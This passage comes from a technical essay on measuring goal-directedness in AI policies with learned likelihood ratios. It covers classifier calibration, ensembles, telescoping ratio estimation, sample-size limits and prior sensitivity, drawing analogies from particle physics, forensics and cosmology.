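Averaging five networks trained from different random initial weights consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network, although some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Larger ensembles did better. Training each network on a different resampling of the data did not always help, perhaps because each network is then trained on fewer distinct examples. Hermans and colleagues suggest that ensembles help because the networks' estimates differ where the data are inconclusive, which widens the regions.

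This benefit may not carry over to the ratio for one policy. Suppose two classifiers score a policy 0.5 and 0.99, which gives ratios of 1 and 99. The average of the ratios is 50. Averaging the scores first gives a ratio of 2.9, and averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives about 10. Hermans and colleagues averaged the ratios, which makes sense for parameters because it spreads probability over more parameter values. A single policy has no such range of values, so the largest ratio simply dominates the average. One advantage of averaging the ratios is that the ensemble passes the averaging test if every member does.

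### Balanced classifiers

Recalibration corrects overconfidence after training. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, try to prevent it by changing the loss. They call a classifier balanced if its average score on one class and its average score on the other add up to 1. For policies, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[s(\pi)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[s(\pi)] = 1.$$

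The best possible classifier always satisfies it. In the two-room world, that classifier's average score is 0.572 for policies from URS and 0.428 for policies from UPS. Adding the condition to the training therefore doesn't change which classifier is best. Delaunoy and colleagues also prove that, for any balanced classifier,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}\left[\frac{s^*(\pi)}{s(\pi)}\right] \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{1-s^*(\pi)}{1-s(\pi)}\right] \ge 1.$$

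In this average sense, a balanced classifier gives the correct class no more probability than the best classifier does. A penalty added to the loss enforces balance. It equals the squared departure from the balance condition times a factor $\lambda$, usually set to 100.

The comparison with ordinary neural ratio estimation again used 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. The ordinary version was often overconfident, especially with little data. Averaged over five runs, the balanced version was cautious on every problem and at every training set size. It extracted less information than the ordinary version when there was little data, but this gap closed as the data grew.

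In a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, the method changed from overconfident to cautious at a $\lambda$ of about 25. At about 1,000 and above, the classifier's scores began to collapse towards 0.5 for every input, which is trivially balanced. Delaunoy and colleagues advise starting with a low $\lambda$ and raising it until the results become cautious, which requires measuring calibration separately.

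The theory is stated for any classification into two classes, so it covers goal and baseline policies. But the inequalities hold only on average and guarantee nothing about an individual ratio. Balance is also a weak condition. Logistic regression and most neural networks add a free constant before computing the score, and any such classifier is already balanced on its training data when its weights minimize cross-entropy. The logistic regression in the two-room world is exactly balanced, yet it gives Switch a ratio of 2.01 instead of 1.17.

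The inequalities are therefore unlikely to explain all of the method's success, and some of it may come from noise in the penalty. The training program estimates both average scores from small batches of examples, so the squared penalty also grows with the variation of scores within each class. Reducing that variation tends to make the scores less extreme. Delaunoy and colleagues attribute the collapse at large $\lambda$ to this noise.

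*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, extends balancing to other inference methods. Its overall claim is a little weaker, that balanced methods are often either close to calibrated or too cautious. The thesis also tests Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of a network's weights instead of choosing one. These networks reduced overconfidence without a balancing penalty and with few training examples. This makes them interesting for policies, where each example may require a whole training run.

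### The ATLAS measurement of off-shell Higgs bosons

The Higgs boson normally has a mass of about 125 GeV. Occasionally it appears briefly with a much higher effective mass, and physicists then call it off-shell. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) measured how often this happens, using collisions that ended in four electrons or muons. The collaboration had already analysed the same collisions with histograms, so comparing the two results shows what learned ratios added.

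The collaboration trained between 100 and 700 networks for each ratio and averaged them, using the most networks for processes that differed most from the reference in the denominator. It also divided the simulated collisions into ten parts and scored each part only with networks trained on the other nine, because networks give overconfident ratios for rare events in their training data. The smallest process had about 240,000 simulated collisions and the largest had 2.4 million.

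The collaboration then required the ratios to pass several tests. It plotted calibration curves against the logarithm of the ratio, which keeps the extreme values apart, and the curves matched the simulation. Reweighting reproduced the distributions of many measured quantities, including some that the networks had not received as input. A second network could not distinguish reweighted collisions from real simulated ones. Finally, the full analysis recovered the correct signal strength (the rate of off-shell production relative to the theory's prediction) from simulated data over a wide range of values, even when the main background came from a different simulator.

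Adding a recalibration step improved the calibration curves but could spoil the other tests, so the collaboration relied on its ensembles alone.

| | Histograms | Learned ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed significance | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Signal strength | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |

The significance measures, in standard deviations, how strong the evidence is against there being no off-shell production. The expected significance is a fairer comparison than the observed one, which was partly luck. The range for the signal strength became about 35% narrower, but only about 17% narrower when ATLAS combined these collisions with data from another kind of decay that it had not reanalysed.

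ATLAS did not rely on the learned ratios being perfect, even after all these tests. It simulated many complete experiments at each signal strength and recorded how the final statistic varied, then set its confidence limits from these results. A remaining error in the ratios would then mostly make the measurement less precise instead of wrong, as long as the simulator is right. (For errors in the simulator itself, the analysis included 127 adjustable quantities.)

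Evaluators can score many random policies and report what fraction reach the learned ratio of the policy under test. A result such as "one random policy in 500 scores this high" is true whether or not the classifier is calibrated. But it is not a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't measure how often goal-directed policies score that high.

### Which tests would work for the policy classifiers

How many of these tests Xu and Rivera's published set-ups would allow depends on the experiment.

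Researchers could run every test on the small random MDPs, where generating thousands of fresh policies from both processes takes little compute. In a world with ten states and four actions, they could even have the classifier score all 1,048,576 policies. If the classifier receives the full description and UPS is the baseline, its ratios should average exactly 1 in every world. This is much stricter than requiring an average of 1 across all worlds, because ratios that are too high in one world can then offset ratios that are too low in another.

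For the taxi, the one-in-$k$ test takes little compute when comparing URS with UPS, because random policies need no training. If many more than 100 out of 100,000 random policies get a ratio above 1,000, the classifier is overconfident. The average and reweighting tests probably wouldn't work for this comparison, because there are so many possible policies that random ones may almost never resemble trained ones. URS and USS policies are harder to tell apart, so all the tests make sense for that comparison, but 50 policies from each process are enough only for a rough calibration curve.

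For the language-model experiments, a calibration curve would show whether the scores are right for new activations from the two fine-tuned models, but not whether they are right for new models.

Xu and Rivera filtered their taxi classifiers by requiring a held-out loss below 0.6. This filter can't replace a calibration test, because the loss depends both on how well a classifier separates the classes and on how well calibrated it is. For example, a classifier that is right 73% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.73 has a loss of 0.58. So does one that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.997. Both would pass the filter, but the first gives the correct ratio of 2.7, while the second gives 332 when the correct ratio is 9.

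Selecting classifiers by their held-out loss also favours lucky ones. If the held-out set contained 20 policies, a classifier that assigned scores of 0.7 and 0.3 at random would get a loss below 0.6 about one time in fifty. Researchers who train many classifiers and keep the best will keep some lucky ones, whose measured loss will make them look better than they are. Measuring the loss again on fresh policies would remove this bias, but it wouldn't show how much of the loss comes from poor calibration.

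## Classifier capacity, input features and sample size

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still give a likelihood ratio on the wrong side of 1. For example, the two-room classifier that receives only the action in Left gives Always left a ratio of 17/24, when the correct ratio is 17/12.

### Ratios for features and ratios for policies

Let $f$ stand for the features that a classifier receives. With unlimited data and enough capacity, it learns the ratio for those features. Because $p_1(\pi) = p_0(\pi)\,G(\pi)$, this ratio is

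$$\frac{P_1(f)}{P_0(f)} = \frac{\sum_{\pi \text{ with } f} p_0(\pi)\,G(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi \text{ with } f} p_0(\pi)},$$

which is the average of the true ratio over baseline policies that share the features. Always left and Stay both stay in Left, and UPS produces them equally often. The average of 17/12 and 0 is 17/24.

In larger worlds, such an average can cover many policies. In the earlier example with ten states and one self-loop in each, the ratio of about 4 for policies with at most one self-loop is an average over 255,879 policies. Some of them could have ratios in the thousands and others a ratio of 0.

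Leaving out information does no harm if all policies with the same features have the same ratio. In the two-room world, the number of rooms in which a policy stays is enough. It is 0 for Switch (ratio 14/12), 1 for the two policies that settle in one room (17/12) and 2 for Stay (0). A logistic regression on this number would still fail, because the ratio rises and then falls as the number grows, but a small neural network could learn the ratio.

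Forensic scientists similarly disagree about whether to compute likelihood ratios from a single similarity score or from the full set of measured features. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) argues that the two approaches differ only in the information they use, and proves that using more information never raises the expected loss of the best decision. In the two-room world, the best classifier identifies the right process for 57% of policies given only the action in Left, and for 62.5% given both actions. This is a good reason to include more features and to state which features a published ratio is based on.

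### Why the environment's graph matters

A classifier needs the transitions as well as the actions, because the same list of actions can be Stay in one world and Switch in another. The transitions form a graph with states as points and actions as arrows. For the small MDPs, Xu and Rivera supplied them as one long list. This makes the task hard, because renumbering the ten states, and the four actions within each state, gives up to $2 \times 10^{20}$ lists that describe the same policy in the same world. All these lists have the same likelihood ratio, but an ordinary network has to learn this from 10,000 examples.

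A graph neural network is built to give the same score however the states are numbered. Each state starts with a few numbers, such as one indicating whether the policy stays there. Each layer then updates every state's numbers from those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, and the network combines the results over all states into one score.

The taxi classifiers had two such layers, with 16 numbers per state. After two layers, a state's numbers depend only on states within two steps of it, and most taxi journeys are longer than that. Such a network can count how often a policy stays in place, but it can't follow a route to its end. This may be why the ratings did not change when Xu and Rivera replaced every action with its opposite.

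A standard graph network cannot distinguish some policies, however many layers it has. Suppose each of six rooms has a door to every other room. One policy goes through all six in a single cycle, and another splits them into two cycles of three. If every room starts with the same input features, the network gives both policies the same score, because each room has one incoming and one outgoing transition under either policy. But with a discount factor close to 1, the true ratio for the two-cycle policy is 0, because an optimal policy would leave the worse cycle for the better one. The length of the loop from each state, one of the hand-made features from the small MDPs, would distinguish the two policies.

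A classifier can also be too flexible for its data. Xu and Rivera tried a logistic regression directly on the taxi policies, and it overfitted. This is expected with 100 policies of 500 actions each, because a weighted sum of 500 inputs can almost always separate 100 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The same classifier is too simple to represent loops, so it can overfit the sample and still be unable to express the true ratio. For small training sets, Cranmer and colleagues recommend models whose output varies smoothly with the input. That suits collisions better than policies, because policies that differ in a single action can have very different ratios, such as 17/12 for Always left and 0 for Stay.

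### The failure to separate USS from URS

In the small MDPs, the classifiers could tell both USS and URS from UPS, but not from each other. This seems odd, because the likelihood ratio of USS to URS is the quotient of the other two ratios. Xu and Rivera conclude that their classifiers and features were insufficient. The true ratio may instead be close to 1, leaving little to learn.

The two-room world shows how close to 1 it can be. In the earlier USS example, only one transition had a reward. If the number of rewarded transitions is instead random, from one to four, the probabilities are as follows.

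| Policy | UPS | URS | USS | USS/URS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, Always right (each) | 25% | 35.4% | 31.6% | 0.89 |
| Switch | 25% | 29.2% | 32.6% | 1.12 |
| Stay | 25% | 0% | 4.2% | infinite |

The best possible classifier correctly tells URS from UPS 62.5% of the time and USS from UPS 60% of the time, but USS from URS only 54% of the time. It would take about 700 test policies to put that 54% two standard errors above guessing. In a world with 40 transitions, the random number averages about 20, so USS typically leaves many high rewards to choose from, much as URS does.

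A weak classifier would make the difference between USS and URS policies even harder to find. URS policies stay in Left 35.4% of the time and USS policies 35.8%, so the ratio for that action alone is 1.01. The same is true of Right. The two classes differ in how they combine the two actions, so a logistic regression that receives both would still give every policy a ratio close to 1.

For the hand-made features, the first explanation is probably right. Self-loops and out-arrows separate optimised policies from random ones, and both USS and URS produce optimised policies. If these features give similar ratios for USS to UPS and for URS to UPS, their ratio for USS to URS must be near 1. The ratio for the whole policy could still be far from 1. Xu and Rivera did separate USS from URS for the taxi, but they used graph networks and also restricted the relevant rewards to 1% of states, so it is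 unclear which change helped. Rerunning the small-MDP experiment with a single rewarded transition and the same classifiers would help settle this.

### Worlds where optimal policies look random

In some environments, the ratio of URS to UPS may also be close to 1. Xu and Rivera found that when each action could lead to any state, optimal policies were spread almost uniformly over all policies, even with sparser rewards. One likely reason is that the future is then worth about the same whichever action the system takes, so most choices depend on the immediate reward. Setting the discount factor to 0 has the same effect, and in the two-room world it gave a ratio of exactly 1 for every policy.

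If the spread were exactly uniform, a system could optimise its reward perfectly and its policy would still provide no evidence of a goal.

Some ratios can be far from 1 even when the spread is nearly uniform. Suppose that in each of ten states, URS picks one favoured action 30% of the time instead of 25%, independently of the other states. The policy that takes the favoured action everywhere has a ratio of $1.2^{10}$, or about 6. That policy would still be unlikely to appear even once in 10,000 draws, so counting repeated policies would not reveal the bias. It would show up in a count of the actions chosen in each state, where the favoured action would appear about 3,000 times instead of 2,500.

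### Processes that are too easy to tell apart

The opposite problem arises in the taxi environment, where small differences in probability multiply across 500 states. Suppose a goal process only avoided one of the six actions in each state and chose at random among the other five. Every policy it produced would have a ratio of $(6/5)^{500}$, or about $4 \times 10^{39}$. A classifier could learn to separate these policies from random ones almost perfectly and still fail to estimate this ratio even roughly.

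The loss hardly changes once the classifier is nearly certain. A goal policy adds 0.00005 to the total loss if its learned ratio is about 22,000 (a natural logarithm of 10), and 0.000000002 if the ratio is about 485 million (a natural logarithm of 20).

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average natural logarithm of the true ratio over samples from the numerator distribution, in units called nats. Classifiers usually estimated the ratio well when the gap was below about 20 nats, and often very badly when it was larger. The gap in the taxi example is 91 nats.

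Lack of data alone can make a classifier's estimate of a likelihood ratio inaccurate. Rhodes and colleagues tested this with two normal distributions that had the same centre, one a million times as wide as the other. Their classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. They searched a grid for the parameter value with the lowest loss, which ruled out both limited model capacity and failed training as causes of error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off. Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error only by a constant amount.

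### Chains of intermediate processes

Their solution is to divide the gap into smaller ones. They create intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, between $p_0$ in the numerator and $p_m$ in the denominator, and multiply the ratios between neighbours:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)} \times \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} \times \dots \times \frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

Each classifier must separate two overlapping sets, so its loss depends noticeably on the size of the ratio. In the example with two normal distributions, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. In a problem with 320 variables, it accurately measured a gap of 80 nats.

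For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues make waymarks by combining parts of two examples. For policies, this means taking the actions in some states from a goal policy and the rest from a baseline policy. In the two-room world, a waymark could take the action in Right from a URS policy and choose the action in Left by a coin toss. For Always left, the ratio of URS to the waymark is 34/31 and the ratio of the waymark to UPS is 31/24. Their product is 17/12, the correct ratio of URS to UPS, whereas multiplying the separate ratios for the two actions gave 0.91.

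For the taxi, one could replace the actions in 20 states at a time, which makes 25 links. In the example with one avoided action per state, each link has a ratio of about 38 instead of $4 \times 10^{39}$. However, the errors from each link add up. An error of 0.2 in each link's log ratio typically puts the final ratio off by a factor of about 2.7 if the errors are independent, and about 150 if they all go in the same direction.

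Each classifier is also trained on different examples from those it later scores. The last link learns from almost entirely random policies but must give a ratio for a fully optimised one. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments. They suspect that sharing most of the weights between classifiers helped, and they call for further study. The mismatch is more worrying with policies, because a mixture of two policies may get stuck in loops that neither would enter alone.

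### Telescoping since 2020

*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods that followed. Some adapt the spacing of the waymarks or choose a better path between the two distributions, and one trains a single classifier with many classes instead of a chain of two-class classifiers. According to *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), the original method requires a separate network for every link and does not fully close the gap between the distributions if there are too few links.

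Many newer methods therefore use a continuous path of distributions $p_t$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. In this notation $p_1$ is the numerator and $p_0$ the denominator. A network learns how fast the logarithm of the probability changes along the path, and adding up these changes gives the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

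The telescoping sum approximates this integral in a finite number of steps, as *A Minimum Variance Path Principle for Accurate and Stable Score-Based Density* (2026) explains. Computing the integral usually requires running the network many times for each example. Chen and colleagues replace the integral with a weighted sum that needs only one run, which made their method up to 68 times as fast as methods that need 75 runs per example.

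These methods suit continuous data better than deterministic policies, since there is no action halfway between picking up a passenger and dropping one off. The theory of Chen and colleagues also assumes the probability density stays above some positive number everywhere along the path. URS violates the equivalent condition for policies because it never produces Stay. A goal process that makes occasional mistakes would satisfy the condition, but it would give most policies extremely small probabilities. So the older method of combining parts of two policies is probably still the best fit.

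Placing URS between USS and UPS, as Xu and Rivera proposed, helps little for the taxi. USS and URS policies are both trained and resemble each other, while UPS policies are untrained, so nearly the whole gap remains between URS and UPS. Waymarks within that gap, such as URS policies with a growing share of random actions, would be more useful.

They also suggest two other intermediate processes, uniform value sampling and uniform trajectory sampling. Uniform value sampling gives every state a random long-run value, draws rewards consistent with these values and returns an optimal policy. This avoids most of the work of solving the MDP, because the values already show which action is best in each state. However, if each transition can have its own reward, any policy is consistent with any set of values. If the draw picks the best action in each state at random, the process is equivalent to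 UPS and closes none of the gap. Uniform trajectory sampling draws a path through the environment, then rewards that make the path optimal, and then an optimal policy for those rewards. It is a more promising intermediate process because the resulting policies are purposeful along the path but may be close to random elsewhere.

### How large a ratio a sample can support

Without intermediate steps or other assumptions, the number of baseline policies limits the ratio that anyone can justify. The earlier limit of about 17, for a classifier that gives top scores to all the goal policies and to none of 50 baseline policies, follows from a general formula. If the baseline process puts a share $p$ of its policies in the top range, a sample of $n$ misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that still has a 5% chance of going unseen is

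$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so the sample supports a ratio of about $n/3$.

| Baseline policies, none in the top range | 95% upper limit on the share | Supported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 17 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

For the taxi, even a ratio of 17 requires 50 baseline policies that were not used to train the classifier. Xu and Rivera kept only about a fifth of their policies for testing, or about ten from each process, which is enough to support a ratio of about 4. The language-model classifiers had only one model per class, so as evidence about models in general they support a ratio of 1.05. Random policies need no training, so a comparison with UPS could use a million of them, which would support a ratio of over 300,000.

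Forensic geneticists use the same formula when a Y-chromosome DNA profile matches nobody in a database. In an example from the University of Washington's *Y STR Profiles*, a search of 29,207 profiles found no match, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 9,750 on the profile's frequency.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can escape this kind of limit without further assumptions. The theorem applies to lower bounds on the KL divergence that hold with high confidence for any two distributions. Such a bound can almost never exceed $\ln N$ when it is computed from $N$ samples of the denominator, even if the numerator is known exactly.

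The proof alters the baseline process so that it returns a goal policy with probability $1/N$ and otherwise works as before. Every policy is then at least $1/N$ times as likely under the baseline as under the goal process, so no ratio can be higher than $N$. But a sample of $N$ policies from the altered process has at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing no goal policies, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the original process. A method that reliably avoids overstating the gap for the altered process therefore can't report a gap above $\ln N$ nats for the original. The limit for 50 policies is 3.9 nats, and guaranteeing the taxi example's 91 nats in this way would take about $4 \times 10^{39}$ policies.

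This does not contradict the 80 nats that Rhodes and colleagues measured. They knew the true value and used classifiers of the right mathematical form, so they could see that the estimate was good. Someone who doesn't know the true ratio for a policy cannot check their estimate this way.

### Caps on reported ratios

Some forensic scientists cap the likelihood ratios they report. Guo, Li and Tang (2026), in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification in forensic science*, converted a deepfake detector's scores into likelihood ratios. Real images mostly scored about 0.4 and fakes about 0.6, with very few images in between. A smooth curve fitted to the scores filled in this nearly empty region and produced some ratios between a thousand and ten billion. There was too little data to support these ratios, so the researchers limited all ratios to between about 1/230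 and 98. More than a third of the ratios in their calibration set fell outside these limits before the cap.

The limits come from adding one imaginary misleading case to each class and checking whether using the ratios would still be better than ignoring them. Suppose a classifier perfectly separates 50 goal policies from 50 baseline policies. An evaluator flags a policy as goal-directed only when its ratio is above $t$, and treats a false alarm as $t$ times as bad as a missed goal policy. Ignoring the ratios means flagging nothing and missing every goal policy, for a loss of 1. With the imaginary cases added, the evaluator misses one of 51 goal policies and wrongly flags one of 51 baseline policies, for a loss of $(1+t)/51$. This is below 1 only if $t$ is below 50, so the upper limit is about 50.

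The same sample thus gives a limit of 17 or 50, depending on the standard. The data support a ratio of 17 with 95% confidence, and at 50 a single unseen mistake would make the ratios useless.

### Assumptions that permit larger ratios

DNA evidence often comes with far larger numbers than counting matches in a database could support, because laboratories multiply the frequencies of the separate parts of a profile. In an example from the State of Maine, one part occurs in 1 person in 55.5 and another in 1 in 16.1, so the two together occur in 1 in 893. Multiplying is valid only if the parts are independent. Most of the Y chromosome passes from father to son as a block, so laboratories can't multiply the frequencies of its parts and often count matches instead. Promega's *Using the YHRD Database for Casework Analysis* says these counts are often overly conservative. It describes an alternative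 that fits a statistical model to the profiles in the database and extrapolates to rarer ones, so the result depends on the model.

Multiplying the probabilities of a policy's individual actions doesn't give its exact probability under URS, because the actions are not independent. But probabilities under UPS are known exactly, so a researcher only needs an explicit formula $r(\pi)$ that approximates the probability of $\pi$ under URS. One option is to multiply together how often URS policies take $\pi$'s action in each state. Averaged over URS policies, the logarithm of $r(\pi)/P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})$ can't exceed the average logarithm of the true ratio, so a poor approximation only weakens the claim.

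McAllester and Stratos note that their limit does not apply to the kind of average this method uses. In the taxi example, action frequencies from 50 goal policies would establish about 65 of the 91 nats, with one imaginary observation added for each action to avoid zero probabilities. Checking this would require another set of goal policies. The approach gives a bound on the average, so it does not give $G$ for any one policy. It also needs a baseline with known probabilities. Nobody can compute these for URS in an environment as large as the taxi's, so ratios for sparsity remain limited by the number of URS policies researchers can train, unless they use a chain of waymarks.

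## Prior mismatch: base rates, reward distributions and policies from neither process

With enough training policies and a suitable classifier, researchers can get the right likelihood ratio for the two processes they used, but the systems they apply it to may differ from the training set in three ways. Goal policies may be more or less common, which simple arithmetic corrects. The systems may also have goals that the goal process rarely draws. Researchers can retrain or reweight the classifier for a different distribution of goals, but they have to choose that distribution themselves. Finally, the policy under test may come from neither process. Researchers can sometimes detect this, but they can't correct for it.

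### Correcting for class proportions

When the two classes are unequal in the training set, dividing the output odds $s/(1-s)$ by the training odds recovers the ratio. Suppose a training set for the two-room world has nine URS policies for every UPS policy. On average, 48 UPS policies include 12 copies of Always left, and the corresponding 432 URS policies include 153. The best score for Always left is therefore 153/165, or 0.927. The output odds are 12.75, and dividing by 9 gives 17/12, the correct ratio. Without the correction, the estimate would be 12.75, but the ratio cannot exceed 4 in a world with four policies.

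*Evidence Networks* (Jeffrey and Wandelt, 2023) derives the same correction for classifiers that compare scientific models. On a logarithmic scale, the correction subtracts the same constant from every policy's result, here $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so it never changes the policies' ranking.

The relevant proportions are those in the data used to compute the loss. If every batch contains equal numbers from each class, the training odds are 1 to 1 whatever the full dataset contains. Histograms of scores need no correction, because researchers normalise them separately for each process. Isotonic regression needs a correction based on the odds in the calibration data.

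The error is often small. Xu and Rivera had 50 taxi policies from each process. Randomly setting aside 20 for testing would typically leave about 42 from one process and 38 from the other, which changes the ratio by about 10%.

### The missing base rate

Xu and Rivera's prior of 0.5 comes from the coin toss that decides which process generates each training policy. They describe it as the prior probability for a policy about which nothing specific is known, but it does not measure how common goal-directed systems are.

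Measuring the base rate directly would be circular, because counting the goal-directed systems in a sample would require a reliable test for goal-directedness, which the classifier is supposed to provide.

In principle, one can estimate the base rate without labelling any individual policy. In the two-room world, UPS produces Stay a quarter of the time and URS never does. If 10% of a large collection are copies of Stay, then 40% of the collection came from UPS and 60% from URS. But this works only if every policy came from one of the two processes. If 40% of the collection were copies of Stay, the same calculation would give a URS share of −60%. For real AI systems, the method could give an answer that is just as wrong but plausible, so the error would be harder to notice.

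Evaluators can instead state the base rate at which their conclusion would change. With a ratio of $r$, a goal is the more likely explanation if the base rate is above $1/(1+r)$. This threshold is 41% for a ratio of 17/12 and about 5.6% for a ratio of 17. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) similarly recommends that cosmologists quote the betting odds and let readers decide whether to take the bet.

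Even with a known base rate, the resulting probability is valid only if the policy must have come from one of the two processes. Jeffrey and Wandelt call this assumption the M-closed limit.

### How the reward distribution changes the ratio

$G$ is a Bayes factor, so it depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Xu and Rivera give the uniform distribution between −1 and 1 as an example, reasoning that multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. This justifies the range but not the shape of the distribution, and it leaves open whether rewards should belong to transitions or to states.

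Both choices matter in the two-room world. The table gives exact ratios to UPS for a discount factor close to 1.

| Reward distribution | Always left, Always right | Switch | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one reward per transition | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Normal, one per transition | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Mostly small rewards, a few large | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Mostly small penalties, a few large | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
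| Uniform, one to four transitions rewarded | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Uniform, one reward per room | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

(The third and fourth rows use an exponential distribution and its negative.)

Moving the rewards from transitions to rooms raises the ratio for Always left and Always right from 17/12 to 2. It lowers the ratio for Switch from 14/12 to 0, because going back and forth then earns only the average of the two rooms. Xu and Rivera use both kinds of reward in the same paper. They formally define URS with rewards on transitions, but use rewards on states in their taxi experiment.

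If most rewards are small and a few are large, Switch gets the highest ratio instead. Switch goes back and forth, using two of the four transitions, so it has two chances to include a large reward. When the large values are penalties, it has two chances to include one, and its ratio falls to 1.

Even the range of rewards can matter if the goal process returns suboptimal policies. One of Xu and Rivera's options accepts any policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With a wider reward range, such as −10 to 10, the same $\epsilon$ would admit fewer policies. The $\epsilon$-greedy option avoids this problem because its $\epsilon$ is the probability of a random action.

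### Prior width in cosmology

Cosmologists encounter the same dependence when they compare models of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In the standard model, the density of dark energy stays constant. A popular alternative adds two parameters that allow the density to change over time. The evidence for each model is the likelihood averaged over its possible parameter values, and the ratio of the two evidences is a Bayes factor.

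*Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) finds that this ratio is highly sensitive to the range allowed for the extra parameters. Physicists usually choose a range for physical reasons, but the favoured models of changing dark energy describe the data rather than follow from a theory. Reward distributions have a similar problem, because no theory predicts which goals AI systems will have.

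Ormondroyd, Handley and colleagues calculate how much the range matters in one case in *Dynamic or Systematic?* (2025). They asked whether the nearby supernovae in a catalogue, which came from other surveys, have a brightness offset from the more distant ones. Such an offset could look like changing dark energy. They gave equal prior weight to every offset between −0.1 and 0.1 magnitudes (astronomers' unit of brightness), and the data favoured values around −0.04.

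A range ten times as wide would add only offsets that fit the data badly, so the average likelihood and the Bayes factor would both fall by a factor of ten. With supernovae alone, the ratio in favour of an offset was about 2.1, so a range 2.1 times as wide would have cancelled the preference. With data from a galaxy survey added, the range would have to be at least 62 times as wide to cancel it, which Ormondroyd and colleagues call completely unreasonable. After the supernova team recalibrated its data, a factor of 13 would have been enough.

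Some prior ranges matter less. *Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* (2026) reports that halving the range of one parameter changed the logarithm of the evidence by less than 0.1. The data hardly constrained that parameter, so the average likelihood was about the same over half the range as over the full range. *No evidence for phantom crossing* (2026) scaled the ranges of two parameters together and found that the overall conclusion held as long as the ranges stayed broad.

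*How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) warns that priors can bias marginal detections, whereas precise measurements are robust. That is a good rule for estimating a parameter, but precision does not protect a Bayes factor in the same way, because widening the prior to include badly fitting values still lowers the average likelihood. A large Bayes factor is safer because the prior would have to be much wider to cancel it.

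For policies, a longer list of possible goals is the equivalent of a wider range. In the world with ten states and two actions, a policy that perfectly matches one specified goal has a ratio of 1,024. If the goal process chooses among 100 equally likely goals, each with a different optimal policy, the ratio falls to about 10. If there is one goal for each of the 1,024 policies, it falls to 1.

### More rewarded states in the taxi experiment

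Xu and Rivera also changed the goal process for the taxi by raising the share of rewarded states under USS from 1% (five states) to 10% (50 states). The classifiers then rated ordinary Taxi policies, tree-search policies and policies altered to stay put less often as significantly closer to USS than before.

One possible explanation is that the original goal process was too narrow. Ormondroyd and colleagues found that a narrow prior range can also lower the Bayes factor by leaving out values that fit the data. Rewarding five states may rarely produce behaviour like an ordinary taxi's, while rewarding 50 may produce it more often.

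The classifiers may also have become less certain. USS with 50 rewarded states is more like URS, so the correct ratios should be closer to 1. The earlier ratings strongly favoured URS, so a loss of certainty would move them towards USS even if sparse rewards described the policies no better. Rating held-out URS policies would help distinguish these explanations. If their ratings moved just as much, the classifiers probably became less certain about everything.

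In either case, a statement such as "this policy looks sparse" is incomplete without the share of states that the goal process rewards.

### Reweighting the training policies

Jeffrey and Wandelt propose classifiers for model comparison that never receive the parameters behind the simulated data, just as the policy classifiers never receive the reward functions. The distribution of those parameters still acts as an implicit prior. Jeffrey and Wandelt applied the method to real data from the Dark Energy Survey to compare two models of how galaxies align with one another.

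They point out that researchers can change this prior by weighting the examples in the loss. For policies, each goal policy's weight would be the probability of its reward function under the new distribution divided by that function's probability under the old one. In the small MDPs, for example, USS rewarded a random number of transitions between 1 and 40. Researchers who want at most four rewarded transitions can give goal policies with more than four a weight of zero, which leaves about 500 of the 5,000.

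Reweighting cannot add reward functions that the original process never draws. For example, it cannot turn transition rewards into room rewards, because independent draws almost never give two transitions into the same room exactly the same reward.

Reweighting also works badly when there are many rewards. Suppose researchers want the reward in each of the taxi's 500 states to average 0.06 instead of 0. A policy's weight is a product of 500 factors, so the weights vary enormously, and a handful of the 50 URS policies would typically have most of the total weight. Training new policies is better in this case, and the taxi is simple enough for that to be practical.

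### Sensitivity analysis

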